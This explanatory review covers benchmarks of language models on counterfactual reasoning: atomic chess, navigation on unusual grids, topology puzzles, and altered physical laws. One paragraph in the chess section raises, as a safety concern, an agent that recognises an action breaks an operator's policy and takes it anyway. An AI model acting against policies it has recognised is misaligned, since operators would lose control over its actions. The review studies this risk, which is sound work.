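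D(p) = max_m W_atomic(p, m) − W_atomic(p, s(p))

In the example, White's chance of winning is 100 per cent after Qxh7 and 0 after Qxa3, so the divergence is 100 points, the largest possible. A tester who requires a higher divergence gets positions in which playing ordinary chess lowers the chance of winning by more.

A model can't solve these positions by ignoring everything it knows about chess, since bishops still move diagonally and pawns still promote. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (2025) makes a similar point about questions outside chess. It argues that methods forcing a model to follow its prompt are useful for correcting facts but may be unsuitable for counterfactual reasoning, which requires keeping some prior knowledge and overriding the rest.

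### Scoring by the chance of winning

Co and Konuganti scored each move by how much it reduced the player's chance of winning, which they call Win% loss. A loss in centipawns is harder to interpret, because 300 centipawns can decide an equal game and hardly matter in one that is already won. Lichess converts a Stockfish evaluation of c centipawns into a winning chance with a formula that simplifies to:

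Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208c))

When a player's evaluation falls from 0 to −300 centipawns, their winning chances drop from 50 to about 25 per cent. The same 300-centipawn fall from +1,000 to +700 lowers them only from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent. *Game Arena* (2026), which rates language models by having them play each other, also converts Stockfish evaluations into winning chances.

Co and Konuganti scored the models on the same positions under both sets of rules, so each position serves as its own control. A position that is cluttered or hard to read in FEN is that way in both games. This control matters because models play worse from unfamiliar positions even under the normal rules.

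### What the models scored

On average, the models lost between 2.1 and 4.6 times as much winning chance under the atomic rules as under the ordinary ones. This happened even when the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, gave the atomic rule word for word. Co and Konuganti calculated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the 200 positions to measure how much the result depends on which ones were included.

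The ratio can mislead because it depends on how well a model plays ordinary chess. A model that lost 2 points per move in ordinary chess and 9.2 in atomic chess would have a ratio of 4.6. One that lost 12 and 25.2 points would have a lower ratio, 2.1, despite playing atomic chess much worse. Models vary widely in how well they play ordinary chess. *Game Arena* rated Gemini 3 Pro at 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the Claude model tested here, at 236. The average losses would be more informative than the ratio, but Co and Konuganti's abstracts give only the ratio.

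More reasoning reduced the models' losses in atomic chess, but not to the level of ordinary chess. So at least part of the original gap came from too little reasoning, which is hard to explain if the models were only repeating moves from ordinary chess.

When Co and Konuganti removed the rule from the prompt, performance collapsed. The interpretation depends on whether the shortened prompt still named the game. If it did, the models could not rely on what they had learned about atomic chess in training and needed the rule in the prompt. If it did not, nothing indicated that the game was atomic chess. The natural response was then the best move in ordinary chess, and the puzzles were selected so that this move was a blunder in atomic chess.

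The gap also did not show when Co and Konuganti compared the two games on unfiltered positions. Someone testing on random positions could therefore have concluded that the models handled exploding captures well. The filtered figures describe the hardest cases, as Co and Konuganti say, and do not predict how much worse a model would do over a whole game of atomic chess.

### Refuting a move and then playing it

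Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning and found a recurring error they call "unpropagated refutation", in which the model correctly works out that a move fails under the atomic rules and then plays it anyway. In the example above, the model would write that Qxa3 removes White's queen and allows Bxf2, and then answer Qxa3.

This error doesn't fit the simplest account of pattern completion, in which a model never takes in the new rule. To derive the explosion and its result, the model has to apply that rule to the position described, which is part of what a world model is for. Co and Konuganti conclude in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* that the models can partly use the stated rules but often fail to choose moves based on them. On this reading, the error arises when a model fails to act on a consequence it has worked out.

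They regard the overall result as evidence of "policy-level memorization", where a policy is a way of choosing moves. They claim that a model has absorbed habits of choice from ordinary chess, and that these habits can override its own analysis. Researchers usually look for memorization by trying to get a model to reproduce text from its training data, which would not detect a habit.

Some of these errors may instead come from failing to find a better move. In the example, a model might reject Qxa3, find that several other moves also lose, and never consider Qxh7 because in ordinary chess that move gives away the queen. If the model then went back to Qxa3 as no worse than the rest, it would appear to have ignored its own refutation. To tell these cases apart, a reader of the reasoning would have to check whether the model had found a move it considered better and still did not play it.

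Co and Konuganti describe playing a move the model has already refuted as the dominant failure in combining the steps of a decision. Their abstracts don't include the share of blunders this error accounts for, or how often the models refuted a move and then avoided it. If the models nearly always avoided the moves they refuted, the exceptions would be lapses, but if they often played them, the analysis would seem to have little influence on the choice.

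A more direct test would separate the two steps. The tester could ask the model what happens after Qxa3, then ask it to choose between Qxa3 and Qxh7, and finally ask for a move without giving any options. *When Should a Language Model Change Its Move?* (2026) did something close to this with Purdue Football Chess, a different board game in which players shoot and pass. It showed a Gemini model 60 pairs of boards. The best shot changed between the two boards in half of the pairs and stayed the same in the rest.

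Gemini chose the best shot on both boards in 12 of the 60 pairs when it saw only the boards. It also got 12 pairs right when the question included information about the opponent's replies, and 57 when it included the odds for those replies. In that game, Gemini could choose well once it had the consequences in numbers, so most of its difficulty was working them out, which is the reverse of the diagnosis for atomic chess. But comparing odds is much easier than comparing chess moves, so the result doesn't rule out a separate problem with choosing in a harder game.

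Co and Konuganti, in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, extend the finding to AI agents, which act through tools such as web browsers and databases. Their models submitted moves through a tool call, a structured message that a program carries out, and sometimes submitted a move they had just rejected in their reasoning. Co and Konuganti consider this a different safety problem from not knowing a rule, since an agent might recognise that an action breaks an operator's policy and take it anyway.

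The comparison is fairly loose, because a losing move in atomic chess, such as Qxa3, is a bad decision but still legal. A closer parallel would be a model that calculated that a capture would explode its own king, which the rules forbid, and then submitted that capture. Counting illegal moves separately from losing ones would show whether this happens.

### Are mistakes just more expensive in atomic chess?

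A single capture can end a game of atomic chess, so a model that was equally careless in both games might lose more in the atomic one. In the example, White has the same 30 legal moves under both sets of rules. In atomic chess, 25 of them let Black win at once with Bxf2, while in ordinary chess none allows immediate checkmate, although several lose the queen. A player who picked moves at random would therefore have a much higher loss in atomic chess, despite having no ordinary habits to overcome.

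Scoring by winning chances deals with part of this problem by putting both games on a scale from 0 to 100, but it doesn't make the positions equally dangerous in both games. The filter guarantees that a severe blunder is possible in every position under atomic rules, but not under ordinary rules. Some positions, especially those from atomic games in which explosions have removed many pieces, may be completely won or lost in ordinary chess. Lichess notes that most moves in such positions barely change the chance of winning. A model's losses in ordinary chess would then be small however it played, which would push the ratio up.

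The conversion from centipawns could also distort the comparison. Lichess based its curve on games between players rated 2300, and an advantage of 300 centipawns may be worth more or less in atomic chess than in ordinary chess. Co and Konuganti describe their scale as calibrated but don't specify in their abstracts which games they used.

The unfiltered comparison partly answers these objections. If mistakes always lost much more in atomic chess, the gap should have appeared in unfiltered positions too, and it did not. But the objections could still apply to the filtered positions, which Co and Konuganti chose partly for how much a player could lose in them. It would help to measure the average loss of a program that plays random legal moves under both sets of rules. It would also help to test models on atomic positions that are just as dangerous but in which the best ordinary move is also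 the best atomic move. If models did well on those and badly on the conflicting ones, danger alone could not explain the difference.

It would also help to know how many of the blunders in atomic chess would have been the best move under ordinary rules, since a model relying on habits from ordinary chess should choose those moves especially often.

Contamination is a smaller threat to this result than to most. Co and Konuganti did not test the models on an unknown game, since atomic chess has been on the internet since 1995, Lichess players alone played 4.9 million games of it in 2021, and the test positions came from public games. But any atomic games in the training data should have helped the models with the atomic questions and narrowed the gap. Training on ordinary games could widen the gap by improving the models' ordinary play, and taking half the test positions from each kind of game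 only partly offsets this. The public games matter more for a future model that scores well, since it might have learned atomic chess during training.

### What human players would add

Co and Konuganti's abstracts mention no human players, so it is unclear whether a ratio between 2.1 and 4.6 is unusual. A strong chess player who has just learned the atomic rules would probably also lose more in atomic chess, for lack of practice. *Rules of atomic* warns newcomers that the rule allowing a player to ignore check "takes a while to get used to". Skill at ordinary chess may also not carry over fully. *Andrey Volgin Wins Atomic Chess Championship 2026* (2026) reports that neither finalist in that year's Chess.com atomic championship held a chess title such as grandmaster.

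A useful comparison would give the same 200 positions to strong players of ordinary chess who were new to atomic chess and to experienced atomic players. If the newcomers had ratios similar to the models', the gap would look like the normal effect of playing an unfamiliar game and would be weak evidence of anything peculiar to language models. The experienced players' results would show how much of the gap remains after practice and so comes from the positions and the scoring.

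The players could also think aloud. People sometimes reject a move, lose track of their analysis and play the move anyway, particularly when short of time. If newcomers with plenty of time rarely did this while models did it often, inexperience with the game would not fully explain the models' error.

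## Finding the way on unusual grids and surfaces

In atomic chess, a model can work out what a capture does and still choose the wrong move. Navigation questions give the model a list of moves through some space, and it only has to work out where they lead, so poor strategy cannot cause a wrong answer.

Yamada, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models*, used walks that return to a place already visited. Each place on a map holds a randomly chosen object. The prompt names the object at each new place and stops when the walk returns to an earlier one, where the model must name the object. In the simplest example, you start at a box turtle, go right to a table lamp, up to a bear, left to a hand plane, and then down, so the answer is the box turtle.

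The walks followed the lines of a square, triangular or hexagonal grid, or went round a ring of dots. In the main comparison, each walk had eight moves and eight named objects, so guessing at random among them would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Map | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid, 3 by 3 | 69 | 90 |
| Ring of 12 dots | 22 | 78 |
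| Triangular grid | 20 | 58 |
| Hexagonal grid | 5 | 41 |

The human scores come from 18 volunteers, who answered 180 of these questions in total. They also found hexagons hardest, so GPT-4's low score on hexagons partly reflects the difficulty of the questions. The drop from the square grid to the ring is more informative, because people lost 12 points and GPT-4 lost 47.

Diagonal directions alone do not explain GPT-4's trouble with triangles and hexagons. When Yamada and colleagues turned the square grid by 45 degrees, so that every move was diagonal, GPT-4 still scored 66 per cent. They suggest that its training data contained far more square grids, in tables, city streets and maze-solving code.

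Another test used a family tree of nine objects, with questions such as "What is the cousin of the moped?" GPT-4 did worse on the tree than on a square grid but better than on a ring. GPT-3.5 and the Llama 2 models, which were weaker overall, did better on the tree than on the square, so square grids were not easier for every model.

### A ring unrolled into a line

One sample question uses a ring of four dots. You start at a palace at the top, go one step clockwise to a gong, two more to a shopping basket, and then two more to a dot you must identify. If we number the dots 0 to 3 clockwise from the top, the palace is at 0, the gong at 1 and the basket at 3. The last move leads to 5, which wraps around to 1, as on the toroidal board, so the answer is the gong.

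A model that treated the path as a straight line would arrive at position 5, where nothing has been named. If it treated the path as a line that ends at the last dot, it would stay there and answer "shopping basket". A model might answer "palace" because it treated every loop as finishing where it began, or because it followed the loop correctly but counted one step too few.

A longer ring does not always make a better question. In one of the 12-dot samples, the moves are 4, 9, 1, 5 and 8 steps anticlockwise, 10 clockwise, 6 anticlockwise and 4 clockwise. On an endless straight line, the fourth and last moves both end at position −19, where there is a safety pin. The safety pin is also the right answer on the ring, so a model that ignored the ring would pass. Two positions that coincide on the line also coincide on the ring, so a model that assumes an endless line either gets the right object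 or ends up somewhere with no object.

In another version, the prompt lists all 12 objects clockwise before the walk begins, starting with a mop, a home theatre, a limousine and a vacuum cleaner, and ending with a laptop. The sample question is what lies 12 steps clockwise from the laptop. The answer is the laptop, because 12 steps make a full circle. But a model that treated the list as a row and stopped at the last object would give the same answer.

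Asking for three steps instead would distinguish the possibilities. The right answer would be "limousine", a model that stopped at the end of the list would still output "laptop", and one that went round but miscounted by one would output "home theatre" or "vacuum cleaner".

Errors in arithmetic may also explain GPT-4's score of 22 per cent on the ring. Each move on the square grid covers one step, but a move on the ring can cover as many as 11 dots, so an eight-move question requires adding and subtracting eight numbers. The prompt also told the models to answer without explanation, which kept them from writing down a running total. Testing the same jumps along a numbered row whose ends don't connect would show how much of the lower score came from arithmetic.

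### Longer walks or stranger shapes?

Yamada and colleagues separated the effect of shape from that of length by fitting a formula to 6,100 of GPT-4's answers. If p is the chance of a correct answer, the formula is approximately:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 3.448 − 0.345 × (number of moves) − (penalty for shape)

The penalty is 0 for a square grid, 1.820 for a triangular grid, 2.117 for a ring and 2.327 for a hexagonal grid. Each additional move adds 0.345, so changing from a square grid to a ring reduced GPT-4's performance about as much as adding six moves. The number of lines on the map had no clear effect once the formula accounted for shape and number of moves.

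The size of the map matters more when the model has to find things on it. Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Stuck in the Matrix*, tested four model set-ups on flat grids of text characters, up to 300 squares a side. In the easiest task, the model had to say which quarter of the grid contained an X. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80 per cent on the five smallest grids to 22 per cent on the five largest, about what guessing would give. The accuracy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 16,000 tokens for reasoning, fell from 98 to 58 per cent.

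The models mostly misread the position of the X, then named the correct quarter for the position they had read. Another task asked for the coordinates of the X after a reflection. Both versions of Claude correctly reflected the position they had read every time, but they never gave the right answer on the largest grids because they had misread the starting position.

The layout of the text also contributed. The original grids had a space between neighbouring dots, and OpenAI's models read each dot as a separate token. Without the spaces, a single token could cover up to 32 dots, and accuracy improved. When Bai and colleagues also drew in the centre lines, the Claude models got nearly every quarter right. So trouble counting characters explained part of the apparent limit on spatial reasoning. In word searches, the models found left-to-right words most easily and vertical words least easily,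 presumably because letters in the same column are far apart in the text.

In another of Yamada and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 read a walk that covered a whole rectangle and had to give the rectangle's height and width. Its accuracy depended on shape as well as size, and long, thin rectangles were harder than compact ones. It got 61 per cent right for three-by-four rectangles but only 10 per cent for two-by-six rectangles, which have the same area. For four-by-six rectangles, which have twice the area, it got 16 per cent.

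These results suggest how to distinguish errors caused by size from errors caused by an unfamiliar shape. Size errors should also appear on an ordinary grid, and should become more common as the grid or the list of moves grows. Shape errors should appear even on small maps, mainly on moves that cross the join. GPT-4's trouble with a ring of 12 dots cannot be the kind that Bai and colleagues found on huge grids, because the ring is so small.

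Xu and colleagues controlled for size in their grid tests by keeping the number of cells nearly constant across two, three and four dimensions, so a model had about the same amount to report whatever the shape. The same method would work for grids with joined edges. Without such a control, a fall in score is hard to interpret. In *MazeEval* (2025), for example, models navigated by coordinates alone and did much worse in larger mazes, but these can also require longer routes.

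### Near misses and defaults

If a model keeps a map and makes occasional slips, its wrong answers should be close to the right place. Yamada and colleagues checked this by measuring, for each of GPT-4's errors, how far the object it named was from the right one, both in steps on the map and in places in the text.

On square grids, GPT-4's wrong answers were one step from the right object on the map more often than random choices would be. They were also more often next to it in the text, so closeness on the map explains only part of the pattern. Questions that listed the whole three-by-three map row by row give clearer evidence. In these lists, an object directly below another comes three places later. GPT-4's errors peaked at three and six places from the right object, or one and two rows. If the model had kept only a list, it should have confused neighbouring items most often.

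The errors on triangular grids showed almost no such clustering on the map. On hexagonal grids, GPT-4 often named the first object of the walk, which was never the right answer. The hexagonal map had three tiles, and the shortest loop on it takes six steps. An eight-move walk that ends at the first place it revisits must therefore end at the third object named, unless the last move goes back one step. A model that always named the third object would have got nearly every question right without any map.

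This explains how GPT-4 could score 5 per cent, well below chance. It may have treated the walk as ending where it began, as a walk round a single tile does, or it may have defaulted to the first object when it failed to track the position. Either way, the low score reflects a consistent bias towards the first object as well as a poor representation of the layout. A fairer test would vary the length of the walk so that the right answer was not always at the same point in the list.

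The number of wrong cells also separates models that have similar scores. After eight events on the grids of Xu and colleagues, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5 got similar numbers of grids exactly right. On the 84 questions where both returned a readable but incorrect grid, Kimi typically had 14 wrong cells and MiniMax 67.

Xu and colleagues also record whether the events should have changed each wrong cell. A cell that wrongly keeps its old value suggests that the model missed an event, while a cell that wrongly changes suggests that the model applied an event in the wrong place. On a toroidal grid, pieces that stop at the edge instead of wrapping around would similarly suggest that the model was treating the board as flat.

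### Changing viewpoint in an ordinary room

Some spatial questions are hard for models even when the space is normal. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on written descriptions of 100 simulated homes in eight languages. The easier questions were about facts in the description, such as what was next to what. The harder ones required models to work out how the room would look from another position, identify what had changed after an action, or give the whole arrangement as a structured list.

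Scores fell sharply on the viewpoint questions. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash correctly answered about 89 per cent of the simplest factual questions but only about 23 per cent of the viewpoint questions. GPT-4o had the best viewpoint average across the eight languages, at 29 per cent. The same drop appeared in every language where a model answered the basic factual questions reasonably well, so neither English prompts nor translation caused it. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026.

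People found these questions very hard too. In a small trial with at least three native speakers per language and no notes allowed, people correctly answered none of the viewpoint questions and about 41 per cent of the questions about changes. Pan and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from having to hold a text-only scene in working memory. But they counted skipped questions as wrong, and people skipped only viewpoint questions and questions about several events. Some of the zeros may therefore reflect people giving up, not what they could have done with more effort.

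The explanation also fits the models less well than it fits people. Reasoning in writing should have helped the models, because they could refer back to what they had written. In English, it raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on the viewpoint questions from 10 to 43 per cent but lowered the score of the small model Qwen2.5-7B by about 16 points. One type of viewpoint question could also be answered correctly by luck. Qwen got 90 per cent of these right in English but between 0 and 3 per cent in most of the other languages, which suggests a habit tied to the English wording.

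If a question about walking round an unusual surface, such as a Klein bottle, uses directions like "left" and "forward", a model may fail because it loses track of the turns rather than because it misunderstands the surface. Compass directions or coordinates avoid this problem, provided that the question defines how they carry over where the surface's edges join.

### Mazes, fences and knots

Topology is the part of geometry that deals with properties that bending and stretching don't change, such as whether a rope is knotted or a fence encloses a field. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 13 picture-based topological tasks. In some tasks, the model answers a question about a scene, and in the others it acts step by step and sees a new picture after each move. None of the tasks uses a surface whose edges join up.

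The table gives the percentage of successes for two OpenAI models. Each task has 150 examples at each of two levels, Easy and Hard.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, Easy | GPT-6 Astra, Easy | People, Easy | GPT-6 Astra, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which points connect in a flat maze | 60 | 99 | 98 | 42 |
| Which points connect in a house | 19 | 87 | 95 | 76 |
| Rotate pipes to connect them | 22 | 99 | 100 | 10 |
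| Match an object to its two parts | 35 | 75 | 83 | 67 |
| Separate colours with one line | 19 | 95 | 100 | 46 |
| Read or compare beads on a string | 8 | 52 | 93 | 55 |
| Follow dots on folding paper | 19 | 83 | 96 | 55 |
| Rearrange blocks through a gap | 81 | 100 | 100 | 3 |
| Sheep inside fences | 55 | 59 | 96 | 11 |
| Count holes in a board | 53 | 67 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Trap a cat on a hexagonal grid | 71 | 97 | 99 | 7 |
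| Classify and count knots and links | 30 | 89 | 92 | 35 |
| Untangle ropes | 4 | 18 | 100 | 23 |

At the Easy level, GPT-6 Astra averaged 76 per cent on the questions and 82 per cent on the action tasks, compared with 94 and nearly 100 per cent for people. Across both levels, it averaged 60 per cent on the questions and 50 per cent on the action tasks. Most other models scored far lower, and none of the six open-weight models succeeded at more than 1 per cent of the action tasks.

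The five people were professional annotators who had watched training videos, worked through 300 practice examples and passed a qualifying round. They also worked on an earlier release of the test, which supplied most of the Easy examples. The models had only the prompt, so part of the gap between the people and the models may be due to the annotators' practice.

The block-rearranging task is the closest to a counterfactual puzzle. It looks like the familiar sliding puzzle, in which only a block next to the gap can move, but at the Easy level any block can jump into the gap. Ge and colleagues examined failures by Gemini 3.1 Pro and InternVL3.5 and found that both models followed the rules of the familiar puzzle. They attributed two-thirds of the failures on this task to misunderstanding which moves were allowed.

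A model that moves only neighbouring blocks, as in the ordinary sliding puzzle, is still making legal moves here, so it gets no sign that it has the wrong rule. But those moves alone cannot reach half of all arrangements, and the step limit is only about a fifth above the shortest solution under the new rule. GPT-6 Astra solved all 150 Easy boards, so it was evidently not limited to the familiar moves. Its score of 3 per cent at the Hard level is difficult to interpret, because that level has a larger board, a different rule for which blocks can move and solutions about three times as long.

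The hole-counting scores may show another default. Some holes have a bar across the middle, and the answer key counts each of these as two openings, though in everyday speech it would be one hole. A third of the Easy boards and all the Hard ones have such a hole. GPT-6 Astra got exactly two-thirds of the Easy boards right and none of the Hard ones, which is what we would expect if it counted every barred hole once and made no other mistakes. Ge and colleagues did not classify this model's errors, so this is an inference. If it is right, the model scored zero on the Hard boards because it counted barred holes differently from the answer key. The annotators' training may have taught them the key's convention.

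Fewer than 2 per cent of the 910 failures that Ge and colleagues classified were outright mistakes about topology. Of the failures on the questions, 48 per cent came from misreading the picture and 34 per cent from unusable answers. Many of InternVL3.5's answers hit the 2,048-token limit before reaching a conclusion.

### Words against pictures

In a smaller test, Ge and colleagues replaced the picture with a written description of the same scene, which shows how much of the difficulty is visual. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 13 to 47 per cent on rearranging blocks and from 25 to 40 per cent on trapping the cat, while InternVL3.5 scored slightly worse on both. Neither model could connect the pipes or draw the separating line from a description, so the picture was not the only obstacle in those tasks.

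On the sheep questions, the description lowered Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score from 61 to 9 per cent. But the model scored 56 per cent with neither a picture nor a description, because it guessed well from the wording and the usual range of answers, so the drop is not strong evidence for pictures. Comparisons of words and pictures need a control that includes neither.

A model can also draw its own picture. *Whiteboard-of-Thought* (Menon, Zemel and Vondrick, 2024) tested GPT-4o on the maps of Yamada and colleagues by having it write a program to draw the walk and then look at the result. This raised its score on hexagonal grids from 8 per cent with written reasoning to 61 per cent, but lowered its score on square grids. GPT-4o could evidently follow the directions on a hexagonal grid well enough to draw them, so its low score with written reasoning did not mean that it lacked the rules of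 the grid.

The benefit depends on what the picture shows. In another test, GPT-4o had to read words drawn with keyboard characters. It scored 22 per cent when the characters were turned directly into an image, slightly worse than with the plain text, and 66 per cent when it could redraw them in its own way.

A picture might even make the task harder on a toroidal board. A flat drawing of the board looks exactly like an ordinary one, with a visible border on all four sides, so the model could learn only from the prompt's text that the edges join.

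## Worlds with different laws of physics

A tester who changes a law of physics can either state the new law or hide it. If the prompt states the law, as in atomic chess, the model only has to work out what follows. Most recent tests with invented physics hide the law, so the model must first infer it from what it observes. Inferring a rule is usually harder than applying one, as Lepori and colleagues found with their word grids, so a model that fails to discover a law might still apply it correctly once told.

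### Applying a stated law

Newton's second law says that force equals mass times acceleration (F = ma), so a steady push makes an object move faster and faster. In a world where force instead equals mass times velocity (F = mv), a steady force of 10 on a mass of 2 gives a constant speed of 5 from the moment the push begins, and the object covers 15 units in three seconds. Under Newton's law, the same push gives an acceleration of 5, and an object starting from rest covers ½ × 5 × 3² = 22.5 units in that time. When the push stops, the object in the F = mv world stops too, while the Newtonian one keeps moving at 15 units per second.

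A tester has to choose the numbers with care. Both laws give a distance of 10 after two seconds, so asking for that distance can't show which law the model used. Asking what happens when the push stops is better, but only if the object is in empty space. A crate on a rough floor stops under either law, so a model could get the answer from familiar examples.

Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, asked 18 models three questions about worlds with altered physics. In the first, gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. In the second, light travels faster where gravity is stronger, and in the third, an invisible substance carries sound through space. Another language model graded the answers. Pei and colleagues predicted that models would fall back on real physics, and they write that none was perfect. But their appendix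 lists perfect scores on these questions for five of the nine large models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o scored 0.89, or 8 points out of 9.

These scores are weak evidence in either direction, partly because of the questions. The gravity question describes a planet in a stable circular orbit and asks how the force on it and its orbit would change if something suddenly pushed it twice as far from its star. The force distinguishes the two laws, since it drops to an eighth under the inverse-cube law and a quarter under real gravity. The orbit doesn't clearly distinguish them, because a planet that keeps its sideways speed escapes under both laws. It has exactly the escape speed at its new distance under real gravity, and twice the escape speed under the inverse-cube law.

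In another example from the study, gravity is twice as strong, and the question is whether an iron ball or a feather lands first in a vacuum. They land together whatever the strength of gravity, so a model could answer correctly without accounting for the change.

### Inferring a law from described events

Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, hid the law but described enough events for a model to infer it. There were three worlds:

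- In the first, F = mv replaces Newton's second law.
- The second follows Aristotle's mechanics, in which heavier things fall faster, a cart stops soon after the pushing stops, and the heavens have rules of their own.
- In the third, Decay World, every measurable quantity loses 1 per cent of its value each second, with no friction or other cause.

Each model read 10 or 12 plain descriptions and had to explain them all with as few rules as possible. In the F = mv world, for example, a block moves at full speed the instant someone pulls it and stops when they let go. In another description, the same thing happens in open space, which rules out friction as the explanation.

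Zhang kept modern terms such as "mass", "acceleration" and "friction" out of the descriptions and banned them from the model's rules, because a model might otherwise have brought in a ready-made theory along with the vocabulary. Even a statement that there was no friction broke the ban.

In the test's four stages, the model inferred the rules, restated them precisely, used them to predict new events and reviewed its own work for mistakes. Each stage ran in a new session that contained only the text of the model's earlier answers. To pass, a model had to succeed at the first three stages and get every prediction right. In the first two worlds its rules also had to be well organised, without repetition and with references showing which rules followed from others. The table shows how many of five trials each model passed.

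| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotle's mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

The totals understate how well the models handled F = mv. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials and failed three of them only because of how it organised its rules. If organisation had not counted, the models would have passed 9 of the 15 trials. They also made 45 numerical predictions, such as how much longer a stone takes to fall from a tower twice as high. In this world it takes twice as long, while under Newton's law it takes about 1.4 times as long. None of the 45 predictions used the Newtonian ratio.

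Zhang attributes Gemini's four failures at the first stage to a return to F = ma. But in three of those four trials, all of Gemini's later predictions were right for F = mv, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Gemini would also have failed the first stage if it had used a banned word or left out a rule, and in either case it could still have predicted correctly.

Models' tendency to fall back on real physics is clearer in Aristotle's world, which they know from textbooks mainly as a mistake. In some trials they explained events with ideas close to density or acceleration that the descriptions did not support. But the grading was sometimes harsh. When Claude wrote that it would not import the standard answer about a feather and an iron ball, Zhang counted this as a leak of modern physics because Claude had named the idea. In another trial, Claude predicted how a feather would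 fall in a chamber without air, when the right answer was that a vacuum is impossible. None of the eight conditions for passing the first stage mentions a vacuum, so a model could meet them all and still get this question wrong.

The models made 60 numerical predictions about Decay World. They got the direction of change right in all 60 and the amount right in 37. Zhang found that the models usually got the amount wrong because they assumed that the decaying quantity was energy. A spring's energy depends on the square of how far it swings. If its energy fell by 1 per cent a second, a swing of 10 centimetres would shrink to about 6 centimetres after 100 seconds, but in Decay World it shrinks to 3.7 centimetres.

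Some of these errors may arise because the imagined world's rule cannot hold for every measurable quantity at once. If a pendulum's swing narrows by 1 per cent a second, the height it reaches falls by about 2 per cent a second, since for small swings the height is roughly proportional to the square of the width. A model therefore has to guess which quantity the rule covers. The total of 0 out of 15 also reflects the strict pass mark. A model that gets each amount right 62 per cent of the time would get all four in a trial right only about 14 per cent of the time.

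The models were poor at finding their own mistakes. In 22 of the 30 trials with an error in the first three stages, the model reported no errors when it reviewed its work. No one appears to have tested newer models on these worlds.

### Finding a law by experiment

Zhang's models could not get more evidence, but *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) let models run their own experiments in 22 simulated worlds of moving particles. In one world the force between particles switches between attraction and repulsion, and in another, invisible particles pull on the visible ones. The prompt included a warning that the laws might differ from ours, but no hint of how.

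A model had up to 16 rounds. In each round, it could place particles, choose their speeds and charges, and set when to measure them. A simulator then returned the particles' paths with random error added. The model could also propose a law and have a program adjust the law's constants to fit the data. At the end, it submitted an explanation in words and a computer program that applied its law. To pass, the model needed a program that predicted new paths closely and an explanation that a language model grader scored at least 9 out of 10.

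Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the eleven models, passed half the worlds at least once in five tries, but only 26 per cent of them on a single try. GPT-5.5 passed 36 per cent in five tries and 22 per cent on a single try. No other model passed more than two worlds in five tries.

Two of Claude's runs in the world with the switching force show how much the result can depend on the choice of experiment. In the successful run, Claude noticed that the particles' speeds rose and fell, so it measured them for longer and found the pattern of the switching. In the other run, it measured only short periods, during which the force looked constant. It settled on a law that fitted those measurements, chose even shorter periods for the next experiment, and submitted its answer after five of the 16 rounds.

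Wiemann and colleagues examined the 50 runs in 11 of the worlds in which these two models' programs predicted badly. They had Claude Opus 4.7 assign each run one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Program broke down when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments did not separate rival explanations | 8 | 1 |
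| Program did not match the model's own explanation | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as random error | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting program | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped experimenting too soon | 3 | 0 |

Claude classified its own failures as well as a rival's, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. But many of GPT-5.5's failures had little to do with understanding the world. In one world, four of its five runs found the correct law and then failed a test in which one particle passed straight through another's position.

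The hardest worlds had hidden structure. In the world with invisible particles, no model ever proposed that they existed. Claude once measured a pull nearly seven times as strong as the visible particles could explain, and attributed the difference to random error and chaotic motion.

### Better scores from the same models

Later work raised these scores without changing the models. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.5 keep several competing explanations of a world at once. It looked for experiments where the explanations predicted different results and wrote down the predictions before running each one. It then revised the explanations that had failed and checked the new versions against all the earlier data.

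With this procedure, GPT-5.5 passed 56 per cent of worlds on a single try, up from 7 per cent. The older GPT-5.4 rose from 2 to 38 per cent. The published percentages fit a test on 11 worlds, so they aren't comparable with the scores for all 22. If these were the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues made public, Zhao and colleagues could have adjusted their method to suit them, and a run on the private worlds would be a useful check. Still, the procedure evidently helped GPT-5.5 find many laws that it missed when it organised the work itself. It passed 64 per cent of worlds in three tries and no more in five, so some worlds were still too hard for it.

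*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method that records each hypothesis and the evidence for and against it. On DiscoverPhysics, the method cut the error in predicted paths by up to 94 per cent compared with the best rival method.

They also sorted the failures of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on two other tests of scientific discovery. In about a quarter of those failures, the model recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis anyway. This resembles the error in atomic chess, where models refuted a move and then played it. Similarly, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that weaker models came up with laws as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones.

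### Exploring without a warning

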